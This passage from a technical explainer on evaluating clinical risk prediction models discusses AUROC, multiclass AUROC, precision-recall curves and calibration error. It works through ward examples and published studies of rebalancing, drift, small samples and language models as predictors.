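AUROC was highest at 18 months, when the calibration slope was worst. A slope of 0.44 on the log-odds scale means that when the model predicts ten times the odds for one patient as for another, the actual odds are only about 2.8 times as high. The Brier score improved over the same period, but mostly because nearly everyone had had the event by then. Giving every patient the average risk would have scored about 0.24 at 6 months and 0.09 at 18 months. The model improved on those scores by about 22% at 6 months and 8% at 18 months.

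Only 10 of the 104 patients in the full cohort were still event-free at 18 months, so a few different outcomes could have changed both the slope and the AUROC considerably. The decline in the slope is a good reason to check each horizon separately, but the study is too small to estimate how large the decline would be in other patients.

Large datasets can also contain less information than they seem to. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* has separate calibration plots for predictions of children's need for intensive care 6–12, 12–18, 18–24 and 24–30 hours ahead. The test dataset had 26,401 cases, and each point on the plots combined at least 200 predictions. The first plot had 389 points, so it included at least 77,800 predictions. Many cases must therefore have contributed more than one prediction, and a point based on 200 predictions may represent far fewer than 200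 children.

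## What AUROC measures and what it leaves out

In the ward example, 13 of the 100 patients died, and the model's predicted risk of death was 0.04 in group A, 0.18 in group B and 0.62 in group C. Suppose staff flag every patient whose predicted risk is above some threshold. Sensitivity is the share flagged among patients who died, and the false-positive rate is the share flagged among survivors. Lowering the threshold raises both.

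| Groups flagged | Deaths flagged | Survivors flagged | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 13 | 0 of 87 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 8 of 13 | 12 of 87 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| C and B | 11 of 13 | 39 of 87 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| All | 13 of 13 | 87 of 87 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Joining the four points with straight lines gives the ward model's curve, and the area under it is 0.78. A model that ranks patients at random produces a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 under it, and a perfect ranking gives an area of 1.

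Counting pairs gives the same number. There are 13 × 87 = 1,131 ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. A pair is concordant if the patient who died had the higher predicted risk. A concordant pair scores 1, and a tie scores one half.

| Patients who died | Survivors with a lower risk | Survivors with the same risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in group C | 75 | 12 | 8 × (75 + 6) = 648 |
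| 3 in group B | 48 | 27 | 3 × (48 + 13.5) = 184.5 |
| 2 in group A | 0 | 48 | 2 × (0 + 24) = 48 |

The total is 880.5, and 880.5 / 1,131 is 0.78. As a formula, with $s_i$ for the predicted risk of patient *i*, $n_1$ patients who had the event and $n_0$ who did not,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}(s_i>s_j)+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}(s_i=s_j)\Bigr]$$

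The area under the ROC curve equals the share of correctly ranked pairs because each of the 87 survivors takes up 1/87 of the horizontal axis. The curve's height above each survivor is the share of patients who died whom the model ranked above that survivor, so the area is the average of these shares. The curve slopes where a patient who died is tied with a survivor, so each tied pair counts as half. Medical papers often call this area the c statistic.

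### AUROC with several outcomes

Treating each outcome in turn as the event gives three one-vs-rest AUROCs for the ward: 0.80 for discharge, 0.69 for remaining in hospital and 0.78 for death. Many papers report only their mean, called the macro-AUROC, which is 0.76 here. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages over six diagnostic categories and then over three languages, so its summary figure of 0.894 combines 18 AUROCs. *Efficient AUC Optimization for Information Ranking Applications* (2015) instead weights each class by its frequency, which also gives 0.76 on the ward.

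Hand and Till proposed a pairwise measure, M, in 2001. For outcomes *i* and *j*, let $A_{i|j}$ be the AUROC of the predicted probability of *i*, computed only among patients whose outcome was *i* or *j*. M is the plain average over all ordered pairs of the *K* outcomes:

$$M=\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}A_{i|j}$$

Each pair of outcomes contributes two values, because the model has a separate probability for each.

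| Pair of outcomes | Ranked by the first | Ranked by the second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharged, in hospital | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Discharged, died | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| In hospital, died | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

M is 0.74 for the ward. The table is more informative than this average because it shows that the model is much better at separating the patients who died from those who went home than from those who stayed.

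Yang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Multiclass AUC*, show how the two approaches are related. If $p_j$ is the frequency of outcome *j*, the one-vs-rest AUROC of outcome *i* is a weighted average of the pairwise values:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{p_j}{1-p_i}\,A_{i|j}$$

The AUROC for death on the ward is 54/87 × 0.86 + 33/87 × 0.65, or 0.78. Discharged patients make up most of the survivors, so the easier comparison, between patients who died and those who were discharged, has the larger weight. If 33 patients had gone home and 54 had stayed, with the same mix of predictions within each outcome, the AUROC would have been 0.73.

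Yang and colleagues prefer M because a rare outcome can have almost no effect on the one-vs-rest average. In their example, three classes make up 50%, 45% and 5% of the cases. One model can't tell the first class from the third when it ranks cases by its score for the first (an AUROC of 0.5), and another separates the first from the second imperfectly (0.8). All the other pairwise values are 1. The first model has the higher one-vs-rest average, 0.98 to 0.94 (the paper prints 0.933, but its formula gives 0.94), but the lower M, 0.92 to 0.97. M has a similar weakness when there are many outcomes, because one poorly separated pair then has little effect on the average. *A Multiclass ROC Curve* (2025) makes this criticism and describes a third approach, the volume under a many-dimensional ROC surface, which is harder to interpret.

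For a clinical model, the separate one-vs-rest values are usually the most useful, because a doctor who asks whether a patient will die can't assume that the only alternative is going home. They also correspond to the class errors in SCE, which likewise treat each outcome against all the others. The pairwise values are worth adding when two outcomes require different care and clinicians could easily confuse them.

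### Why AUROC ignores the size of the probabilities

If *g* is a strictly increasing function, then for any two patients with scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, $g(s_i)>g(s_j)$ exactly when $s_i>s_j$, and $g(s_i)=g(s_j)$ exactly when $s_i=s_j$. Replacing every score *s* with *g*(*s*) therefore leaves every term in the pair formula unchanged, so the AUROC stays the same.

Dividing every predicted risk by 100 preserves their order, so ADNEX would keep its AUROC while its O:E ratio went from 1.23 to 123. Van Calster and colleagues call AUROC "semi-proper" because the correct probabilities give the best expected value, but so do infinitely many wrong ones. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes AUROC as a measure of the ideally calibrated version of a model, which a hospital may not have.

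The word "strictly" matters because rounding can tie two patients, even though it never reverses their order. If the ward's software rounded each risk of death to 0 or 1, groups A and B would both get 0, and the AUROC would fall from 0.78 to 0.74.

The proof also assumes that one function acts on one score. With several outcomes, recalibration can break this assumption. Temperature scaling divides all of a patient's logits, the raw class scores $z_k$, by a fitted number *T* before converting them into probabilities. The probability of the first class is then

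$$p_1=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq 1}e^{-(z_1-z_j)/T}}$$

With two classes, $p_1$ depends only on the first logit minus the second and rises with that difference at any positive *T*, so changing *T* doesn't change the order of the patients. With three classes, $p_1$ depends on two differences, and *T* changes how much each affects $p_1$ relative to the other, so the order can change.

| Logits | First class at *T* = 1 | First class at *T* = 5 |
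|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, −10) | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| (2, 1, 1) | 0.58 | 0.38 |

For the first patient, the third class is so far behind that it adds almost nothing to the sum at *T* = 1 and 0.09 at *T* = 5. For the second patient, both other classes are close behind the first, and the sum grows from 0.74 to 1.64. The ranking of the two patients reverses at a *T* of about 1.44. If the first class is death and only the second patient dies, the pair is concordant before the correction and discordant after it.

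Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes within one patient, so the most likely class and the accuracy stay the same. With three or more outcomes, however, it can change how patients rank by their predicted probability of a given class, so an evaluator has to recompute the AUROCs.

### What AUROC is good for

AUROC needs no decision threshold, so researchers can compare models on the same patients before deciding how to use the predictions. It also does not depend directly on how common the event is. For example, duplicating every survivor's record would double both the number of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, and the number of those pairs ranked correctly, so the AUROC for death would not change. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated 10,000 cases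 with events and non-events in ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99. Over 1,000 repetitions, the median AUROC of each of their three classifiers was the same at every ratio. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) reports similarly stable AUROCs for six models, apart from small fluctuations when the event was extremely rare.

This holds only if the predictions within each outcome have the same distribution, as they did in Richardson and colleagues' simulation. Real populations usually differ in other ways. Suppose the ward admits another 100 patients for minor procedures, the model gives each a 1% risk of death, and none dies. This adds 1,300 concordant pairs, and the AUROC rises from 0.78 to 0.90, although the model is no better at ranking the original 100 patients. AUROCs from two hospitals are therefore comparable only if the hospitals have similar patients.

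Van Calster and colleagues argue that no AUROC value marks a model as useful, because AUROC doesn't account for the harm done by false positives and false negatives. Pinker (2018), in *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers*, raises this problem with a deep learning model that predicted death within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.95. If 100 of 10,000 patients will die in that time, a model with an AUROC of 0.95 might flag 80 of them and 7% of the others, which is 693 false alarms. That many false alarms could be acceptable if each means an extra visit from a nurse, but clearly not if each means a transfer to intensive care.

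AUROC also averages over thresholds that no clinician would use. Van Calster et al. (2020) compared two well-calibrated models whose ROC curves had different shapes. At a risk threshold of 20%, the model with the lower AUROC had the higher net benefit. Its sensitivity was almost the same (96.7% against 97.0%) and its specificity was much higher (26.4% against 19.1%).

### The dispute over precision-recall curves

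Many researchers reject AUROC for rare outcomes and use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) instead. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who have the event, and recall is another name for sensitivity. Average precision is a common way to estimate the AUPRC.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, use an example of 20 cases to show that the proportion of flagged cases that are true positives depends on how common events are. Their classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6. With 10 events, the proportion is 60%. With 5 events, it falls to 33%, although sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) gives an example with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32. *Consecutive prediction of adverse maternal outcomes of preeclampsia* used AUPRC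 for each day from 0 to 13 because the AUROC can be fairly high despite poor sensitivity when few women have an adverse outcome.

The main objection to AUPRC is that it depends on how common the event is as well as on how well the model ranks patients. A random ranking has an expected AUPRC equal to the prevalence, not 0.5. The ward model's average precision for death is 0.32, against a prevalence of 0.13. Doubling the number of survivors, as before, lowers the average precision to 0.19 without changing the ranking. Richardson and colleagues found that subtracting the prevalence or dividing by it does not remove the dependence on prevalence. A change in AUPRC from one day of a hospital stay to another may therefore mean only that the outcome has become more or less common among the patients who remain.

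McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out what separates the two measures. Let *t* be the score of a random patient with the event, FPR(*t*) the false-positive rate at that threshold, *F*(*t*) the share of all patients who score above it, and π the prevalence. Without ties,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=1-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{FPR}(t)\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{AUPRC}=1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right]$$

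Near the top of the ranking, *F*(*t*) is small, so false positives there reduce the AUPRC more. Suppose ten patients are ranked from highest to lowest predicted risk, and the second and ninth have the event. The AUROC is 0.50 and the average precision is 0.36. Swapping either the first two patients or the eighth and ninth raises the AUROC to 0.56. The average precision rises to 0.61 after the swap at the top, but only to 0.38 after the lower one.

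The choice between AUROC and AUPRC depends on how the hospital will use the predictions, not only on how rare the outcome is. If a team can visit only the ten patients with the highest predicted risk, errors among those patients matter most, and AUPRC reflects this. If missing a death is the greater harm, the errors that matter most are low predictions for patients who die, and AUPRC gives these little weight.

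McDermott and colleagues also warn that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups where the event is more common. In one simulation of two groups, with event rates of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly shuffled the scores slightly and kept the best of 15 versions. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, but selecting by AUPRC worsened it in the group with the lower rate. On real datasets, the effect appeared when the groups' event rates differed widely, and the results were mixed when the rates were similar.

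Van Calster and colleagues see no reason to call AUROC misleading, and they object that AUPRC ignores true negatives, the patients whom a model correctly spares from treatment. But supporters of AUPRC are right that a high AUROC does not show how many false alarms a model raises. The most direct remedy is to report precision and sensitivity at the threshold that clinicians will use, at the local prevalence. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early cancer in the oesophagus, points out that neither AUROC nor AUPRC shows the burden of false positives. Neither can reveal wrong probabilities, because both stay the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the predicted probabilities.

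## When AUROC and static calibration error disagree

AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so anything that shifts, stretches or squeezes the probabilities without reordering them can ruin calibration while leaving AUROC unchanged. The distortion can come from the training method, too few patients in the development data, using the model at another hospital, or the passage of time.

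Few of the studies below report SCE, but most concern a binary outcome, for which SCE equals the ECE of the event probability. Some report the O:E ratio or the calibration intercept and slope instead. These still give a lower limit for a binary SCE, because it can't be smaller than the difference between the mean predicted risk and the event rate, which is its value with a single bin.

### The training objective

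Most classifiers learn by minimising log loss, which is −ln *p* when the model gave probability *p* to the outcome that occurred. Across many similar patients, predicting the true risk gives the lowest average log loss, so training rewards correct probabilities. Some other training objectives lack this property.

*Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (Sadanandan, 2026) describes a network that made hourly predictions, for 74,822 intensive care stays, of whether a patient would die or newly need a ventilator or drugs to support blood pressure within 24 hours. At least one of these events followed 2.8% of the predictions. On 823,641 test predictions, the AUROC was 0.786 and the ECE was 0.213. Nearly all the predicted risks were below 0.5, where the ECE is the same whether it is calculated from the probability of the event or the probability of the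 most likely class.

Most of that error must come from overestimation, because underestimation can't contribute more than the event rate, 0.028. The average predicted risk was therefore between 18% and 24%.

The objective was focal loss, which multiplies the log loss by (1 − *p*)² so that training concentrates on the cases the model gets wrong. Once a patient who stays stable has a predicted risk of 10%, the multiplier is 0.01, and the network gains almost nothing by lowering the risk further. Sadanandan also gave events three times the weight of non-events. For patients with a true risk *q*, a predicted risk *p* and an event weight *w*, the average loss is

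$$L(p) = -w\,q\,(1-p)^2\ln p \;-\; (1-q)\,p^2\ln(1-p)$$

With *q* = 0.028 and equal weights, the loss is lowest at a predicted risk of about 0.21. With *w* = 3 it is lowest at about 0.29, so a network that minimised this loss perfectly would predict a risk of about 29% when the true risk is 2.8%. Higher true risks still get higher predictions, so the ranking does not change. Sadanandan also used label smoothing, which replaces the outcomes 0 and 1 with values slightly inside that range and pushes low predictions up further. The experiment did not separate the three effects.

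Temperature scaling with *T* = 0.26 reduced the ECE to 0.024 and left the AUROC unchanged. This scaling changes a predicted risk of 29% to 3%. Sadanandan fitted *T* on the test set and says that a real application should use separate data. A single parameter fitted to so many predictions is unlikely to overfit much, but the reduced ECE was still not measured on independent data.

An ECE of 0.024 is large for an event with a frequency of 2.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.076 to 0.030, but giving everyone a risk of 2.8% would have scored better, at 0.027. The score is probably still this high partly because temperature scaling raises predictions that are already above 50%. It turns 60% into 83%, although only a quarter of the predictions above 47% preceded an event.

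An evaluator can often spot this cause by checking in the methods section whether the developers used log loss. In the validation data, it appears as a calibration slope far from 1. A *T* of 0.26 corresponds to a slope of about 3.8, which means the predictions were much too close to 50%. Guo and colleagues' image classifiers, trained with ordinary log loss, instead made predictions that were too extreme.

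Focal loss can't fully explain Sadanandan's results, because the comparison models, a logistic regression and boosted trees, did not use it and had even worse Brier scores (0.210 and 0.116). Rebalancing the outcome would produce scores like these.

### Rebalancing a rare outcome

Developers often rebalance the training data when an outcome is rare. They may discard patients without the event (undersampling), duplicate patients with it (oversampling) or create artificial patients by interpolating between real ones (SMOTE). Many aim for equal numbers of events and non-events.

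Suppose 5% of 10,000 patients have the event, which makes 500 events and 9,500 non-events. Undersampling to equal numbers keeps all the events and a random 1 in 19 of the non-events. Among 100 patients who share the same predictor values and have a true risk of 5%, there were 5 events and 95 non-events. After undersampling there are 5 of each, so the model learns a risk of 50%. In general, if the true event rate is π and the rate in the training data is π′, rebalancing changes the odds of every patient by the same factor:

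$$\text{odds}_{\text{trained}}=\text{odds}_{\text{true}}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

With π = 0.05 and π′ = 0.5, the factor is 19.

| True risk | True odds | Odds × 19 | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.19 | 16% |
| 5% | 0.053 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.250 | 4.75 | 83% |
| 50% | 1.000 | 19.00 | 95% |

Duplicating each event 19 times, or giving it 19 times the weight in the log loss, has the same effect. Every prediction rises by ln 19, or 2.94, on the log-odds scale, so the order of the patients doesn't change. An otherwise perfect model would have a calibration intercept of −2.94 and a slope of 1.

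*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) provides data that can check this formula. The researchers developed logistic regressions to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, using data from 2,695 premenopausal women, 19.2% of whom had a malignancy, and tested them on another 674. By the formula, rebalancing should lower the calibration intercept by 1.44 at this event rate. The intercept was about 0.05 without rebalancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 in both cases. The researchers did not report SCE or ECE.

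At a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary models detected only about 30% of the malignancies, with a specificity of 96%. Rebalancing raised sensitivity to about 70% and lowered specificity to about 76%. Lowering the threshold to 0.192 without rebalancing had a similar effect and kept the probabilities usable. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also simulated 24 scenarios, with event rates of 30%, 10% and 1%, and found no systematic gain in AUROC from rebalancing.

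They studied only logistic regression, but Carriero and colleagues later ran simulations with several machine-learning algorithms. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in those simulations the models without rebalancing always had equal or better calibration, and that recalibration did not fully repair the rebalanced models. A constant shift in the log-odds would be easy to reverse, so rebalancing must do other damage. For example, undersampling throws data away, and in the ovarian study it lowered the calibration slope of the ordinary logistic regression from 0.99 to 0.85.

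Andersen and colleagues then tested the three methods on ten real datasets with 605,842 patients. They asked the developers of several published models to retrain them, changing only the class balance. Event rates ranged from 1.85%, where the formula gives a factor of 53, to 35%, where it gives less than 2. The typical change in AUROC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. The Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080, and the calibration intercepts and slopes moved away from their ideal values.

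Partial rebalancing causes the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained hospital models with five non-events for each event. For sepsis, which had an incidence of 1.5% at one hospital, the formula gives a factor of 13, which turns a 1.5% risk into 17%. The raw models did overestimate risk, and the researchers recalibrated them before use.

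Rebalancing can be recognised from a model's results. The mean predicted risk is close to the event rate in the rebalanced training data, often 50%, and the calibration intercept is close to minus the logarithm of the factor by which rebalancing multiplied the odds of the event. The methods section may also mention SMOTE, resampling or "balanced" class weights.

### Drift over calendar time

If better surgery halves every patient's odds of dying, their order of risk stays the same and the AUROC hardly changes. But a model fitted before the improvement now overestimates everyone's risk, a problem known as calibration drift.

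*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) describes two large examples. In the first, Davis and colleagues used several algorithms to develop models that predict kidney injury acquired in US Veterans Affairs hospitals. They developed the models on admissions from 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUROC stayed at about 0.75, but all the models increasingly overestimated the risk as the incidence fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have an O:E ratio of 0.81, but this would add as little as 0.015 to a binary SCE, which is easy to overlook.

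The second example is EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, applied to 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland.

| Period | Observed mortality | Mean predicted risk | O:E ratio | Lowest possible SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (2001) | 4.1% | 5.6% | 0.73 | 0.015 |
| End (2011) | 2.8% | 7.6% | 0.37 | 0.048 |

Observed mortality fell while predicted mortality rose. By the end, the model expected almost three times as many deaths as occurred.

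Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found much less drift. They trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals and tested them on data from later years, 2018 to 2021 at the first hospital and 2019 to 2021 at the second. The AUROCs did not differ significantly between years, and the ECE showed no clear upward trend. However, the calibration curves for sepsis and delirium at the first hospital moved away from the diagonal at higher predicted risks, and the sepsis curve at the second hospital shifted slightly.

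An average over all patients can hide such a shift, because few patients have a high predicted risk of sepsis. The alert rate was more sensitive to it. At the first hospital, the share of patients whose predicted risk crossed the alert threshold of about 2.7% rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although the incidence of sepsis was 1.7% in both years. If 5% of patients move from a predicted risk of 2% to one of 3%, the ECE changes by at most 0.0005, but staff receive five more alerts per 100 patients. The researchers found no significant change in net benefit. They suspect that changes in diagnostic coding caused the shift. The kidney injury models, whose outcome came from laboratory values instead of codes, showed no shift.

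Drift can also affect accuracy as well as calibration. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) describes three models that predicted death, readmission and pneumonia in surgical patients between 2014 and 2023. Accuracy and calibration deteriorated in all three, and the monitoring system triggered two, six and four recalibrations respectively. *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System* reports that Veterans Affairs recalibrates its hospital mortality model every year to keep up with changes in diagnosis, coding, treatment and outcomes.

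Pooling several years of validation data can hide drift, just as pooling landmark times can hide errors. Plotting the O:E ratio and the alert rate by quarter or year is a simple way to find drift.

### A new hospital or population

ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, had an AUROC of 0.91 but an O:E ratio of 1.23 in new patients. The mean predicted risk was nine percentage points below the observed rate of malignancy, so a binary SCE would be at least 0.09. Van Calster and colleagues also report a calibration intercept of 0.81, meaning the odds of malignancy were typically about 2.2 times as high as predicted. Because the calibration slope was near 1, a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to an actual risk of about 20%.

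Despite this underestimation, ADNEX identified 414 of the 434 malignancies at the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, because most women with malignancies had predicted risks well above it.

A change in event rate alone can cause such errors. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, developed models on one group of patients and tested them on another. In a stroke trial, 80% of the development patients and 55% of the test patients died or became dependent on others. In a sepsis dataset, the event rate was 4.9% in the development group and 19% in the test group. The rebalancing formula applies here too, because a model from a population with a higher event rate resembles one from enriched training data. The formula predicts calibration intercepts of −1.2 for stroke and +1.5 for sepsis. The observed median intercepts were −1.1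 to −1.5 for stroke and +1.2 to +1.5 for sepsis, and every type of model had the error. The average distance between predicted and observed risk, measured by the ICI, was 0.20 to 0.22 for stroke and 0.12 to 0.14 for sepsis.

The formula assumes that patients with the same outcome have similar predictor values in both places. If their predictor values also differ, the calibration slope and the ranking of patients can get worse too.

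In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained and tested five classifiers using the records of 400 patients at a hospital in India, 62.5% of whom had chronic kidney disease. All five had an AUROC of 1.00 on the 61 test patients from that hospital, but before recalibration the ECE (with ten equal-width bins) was 0.019 for boosted trees and 0.345 for logistic regression. The logistic regression ranked every patient with the disease above every patient without it, but it gave 14 of the 23 patients without the disease a risk above 50%.

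Eniolade then applied the recalibrated models to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, 23.7% of whom had the disease. The AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, and the ECE rose to between 0.68 and 0.76. A model that gave all 97 patients a risk of 100% would have an ECE of 0.763, because 76.3% of them did not have the disease. Four of the five models had an ECE of 0.753 or more, so they probably gave almost every patient a risk close to 100%.

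The lower prevalence in Boston can't explain why the ranking failed. The Boston records lacked seven of the model's 24 predictors, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from the Indian data. The Boston sample was also a small public demonstration dataset, which Eniolade used as a stress test rather than a formal validation. The result illustrates the risk of missing and mismatched predictors more than it estimates how such models usually perform elsewhere.

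Comparing event rates before using a model gives an early warning of miscalibration. An observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio far from 1 with a calibration slope near 1 suggests that the main change is in the overall level of risk. If the AUROC has also fallen sharply, the evaluator should check the predictors, their units and the outcome definition before recalibrating.

### Small development samples

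Models developed on too few patients tend to overfit. The calibration slope then falls below 1, while the O:E ratio can stay close to 1 and the ranking of patients may worsen only slightly.

The main part of Ebrahim's study was a simulation in which the true risk of every patient was known. Ebrahim registered the analysis plan in October 2026, before running the simulation. Ebrahim compared a form of logistic regression designed for small samples (Firth regression with a corrected intercept) with three tabular foundation models: TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2. These models are neural networks already trained on a very large number of artificial tables. They take the development data as a prompt and estimate each new patient's risk without further fitting.

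With 200 development patients and an event rate of 10%, the median calibration slope of the logistic regression was between 0.72 and 0.75. At an event rate of 3%, which gives about six events, it could be as low as 0.53. The foundation models' predictions were less extreme at this sample size, and those of TabPFN-3.5 tended, if anything, to be slightly too moderate.

Larger samples helped less than one might expect. Ebrahim called a model weakly calibrated if its true calibration intercept was within 0.1 of 0, its slope within 0.1 of 1, and its mean predicted risk within one percentage point of the true value (0.3 points at the lowest event rate). The table shows the share of simulated samples of 3,000 patients that produced a weakly calibrated model. The ranges cover four relationships between predictors and outcome.

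| Event rate | Logistic regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35–50% | 1–3% |
| 10% | 63–78% | 8–13% |
| 30% | 75–83% | 29–39% |

Even with 3,000 patients, a developer using logistic regression of exactly the right form could easily be unlucky. Common rules would have set the minimum sample size at between 323 and 1,845 patients in these scenarios, but they are designed to give an expected slope of about 0.9, which is at the edge of Ebrahim's definition.

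TabICLv2 did worse mainly because it divides its logits by 0.9 by default, which makes every prediction more extreme. When Ebrahim changed the divisor to 1.0, the share of well-calibrated samples at an event rate of 10% rose from 8–13% to 62–71%. At an event rate of 3%, the default also made the mean predicted risk about 0.6 percentage points too low. This error is a fifth of the true risk, but it could add as little as 0.006 to SCE.

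SCE is generally poor at detecting this kind of error. With 200 development patients, the logistic regression's predictions differed from the true risk by an average of between 0.018 and 0.040. Chance alone can produce a larger SCE, about 0.058, in a validation set of 300 patients. The calibration slope tests directly for predictions that are too extreme, although it also needs a reasonable number of events. A reader can often anticipate the problem by comparing the number of events in the development data with the number of predictors.

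### Added data types

Adding a new kind of data can improve a model's ranking without improving its probabilities. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) predicted 25 conditions in intensive care patients from health records, chest X-rays or both. The ECE values in the table are averages over the 25 conditions. SCE averages over classes in much the same way, but here one patient can have several conditions at once.

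| Model | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Health records only | 0.681 | 0.014 |
| Chest X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.094 |
| Both (MeTra) | 0.707 | 0.023 |
| Both (DrFuse) | 0.726 | 0.025 |
| Both (MedFuse) | 0.739 | 0.021 |
| MedFuse, rare conditions up-weighted | 0.742 | 0.049 |
| MedFuse, group-aware priors | 0.743 | 0.083 |

Adding X-rays to the records with MedFuse raised the AUROC by 0.058. The ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.021, but it varied by about 0.007 between training runs, so we can safely conclude only that calibration did not improve. The last two rows, both attempts to help with rare conditions, show a clearer conflict. They have two of the three highest calibration errors but also the highest AUROCs in the table, by a tiny margin, so a team that chose its model by AUROC alone would choose the last one.

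Lechuga López and colleagues also conclude that the models are severely miscalibrated for patients who have a condition, with an average error of 0.49 for MedFuse. As in the coding mistake described earlier, the formula uses only those patients, so even a perfectly calibrated model would appear miscalibrated. If a condition affects 20% of patients and the model correctly gives everyone a risk of 20%, the error for patients who have the condition is 0.80. Up-weighting rare conditions raises the predicted risks, which reduces this error even as the ordinary ECE more than doubles. The ordinary ECE is therefore the better guide to these models' calibration.

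The experiments do not show why calibration failed to improve. Evaluators should recompute calibration whenever a model gains a new input, even if the old version was well calibrated.

### Language models as clinical predictors

A language model can read a patient's notes and state a probability, even if its developers never trained it to. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) tested this on 500 questions about later events in a hospital stay, such as whether a patient would need dialysis. About 25% of the answers were yes. The models date from 2025, so the results do not describe the newest ones.

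| Model | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 0.70 | 0.127 | 0.199 |
| gpt-oss-120b, after training on past cases | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.80 | 0.042 | 0.146 |
| The same probability for every question | – | – | 0.200 |

The prompted open model, gpt-oss-120b, ranked the questions moderately well, but its miscalibration cancelled out that benefit, leaving its Brier score practically the same as that of a constant prediction. Turtel and colleagues then trained it on 6,400 questions with known answers, using the log score (log loss with the sign reversed) as the reward. Both measures improved, which fits the earlier point about training objectives. GPT-5 did about as well without such training, so prompted language models are not always poorly calibrated.

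The test is too small to rank the two better models. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread predictions would have an ECE of about 0.045 on 500 independent questions, but these questions came from only about 50 hospital stays. A language model also predicts whatever event the question names, so good average calibration over dialysis, blood cultures and death does not guarantee good calibration for death alone. The authors work for a company that sells the training method.

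### Good calibration without useful ranking

The opposite disagreement occurs when a model predicts the outcome frequencies from the development data for every patient. Its SCE is close to zero as long as the population stays the same, but its AUROC is exactly 0.5 because every pair of patients is tied.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) included such a baseline in a side experiment on diabetes patients. The task was to predict whether a hospital stay would be followed by no readmission, readmission within 30 days or a later readmission, and the test set had 6,998 cases. The ECE covers only the class predicted as most likely, with 15 equal-width bins, and the AUROC is for readmission within 30 days.

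| Model | ECE | AUROC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same probabilities for everyone | 0.0017 | 0.50 | 0.886 |
| Ensemble of decision trees | 0.0066 | 0.66 | 0.828 |

Choosing by calibration error alone would select the useless model, but its lower ECE does not show that it is better calibrated. With all the predictions in one bin, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.005 in a dataset of this size. A perfectly calibrated model whose predictions filled four bins equally would have an expected ECE of about 0.009, so the 0.0066 of the tree ensemble for 30-day readmission is no sign of a problem. Its calibration slope was 1.05 (confidence interval 0.91 to 1.19). Choosing by log loss, which reflects ranking as well as calibration, would correctly select the tree ensemble.

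Milder versions of this case are common, because a model with one or two weak predictors gives nearly everyone a risk close to the average, which leaves little room for calibration error. A histogram of the predicted risks shows the lack of spread. Comparing the model's log loss or Brier score with that of the base-rate model shows whether the predictions add anything.

### The four combinations

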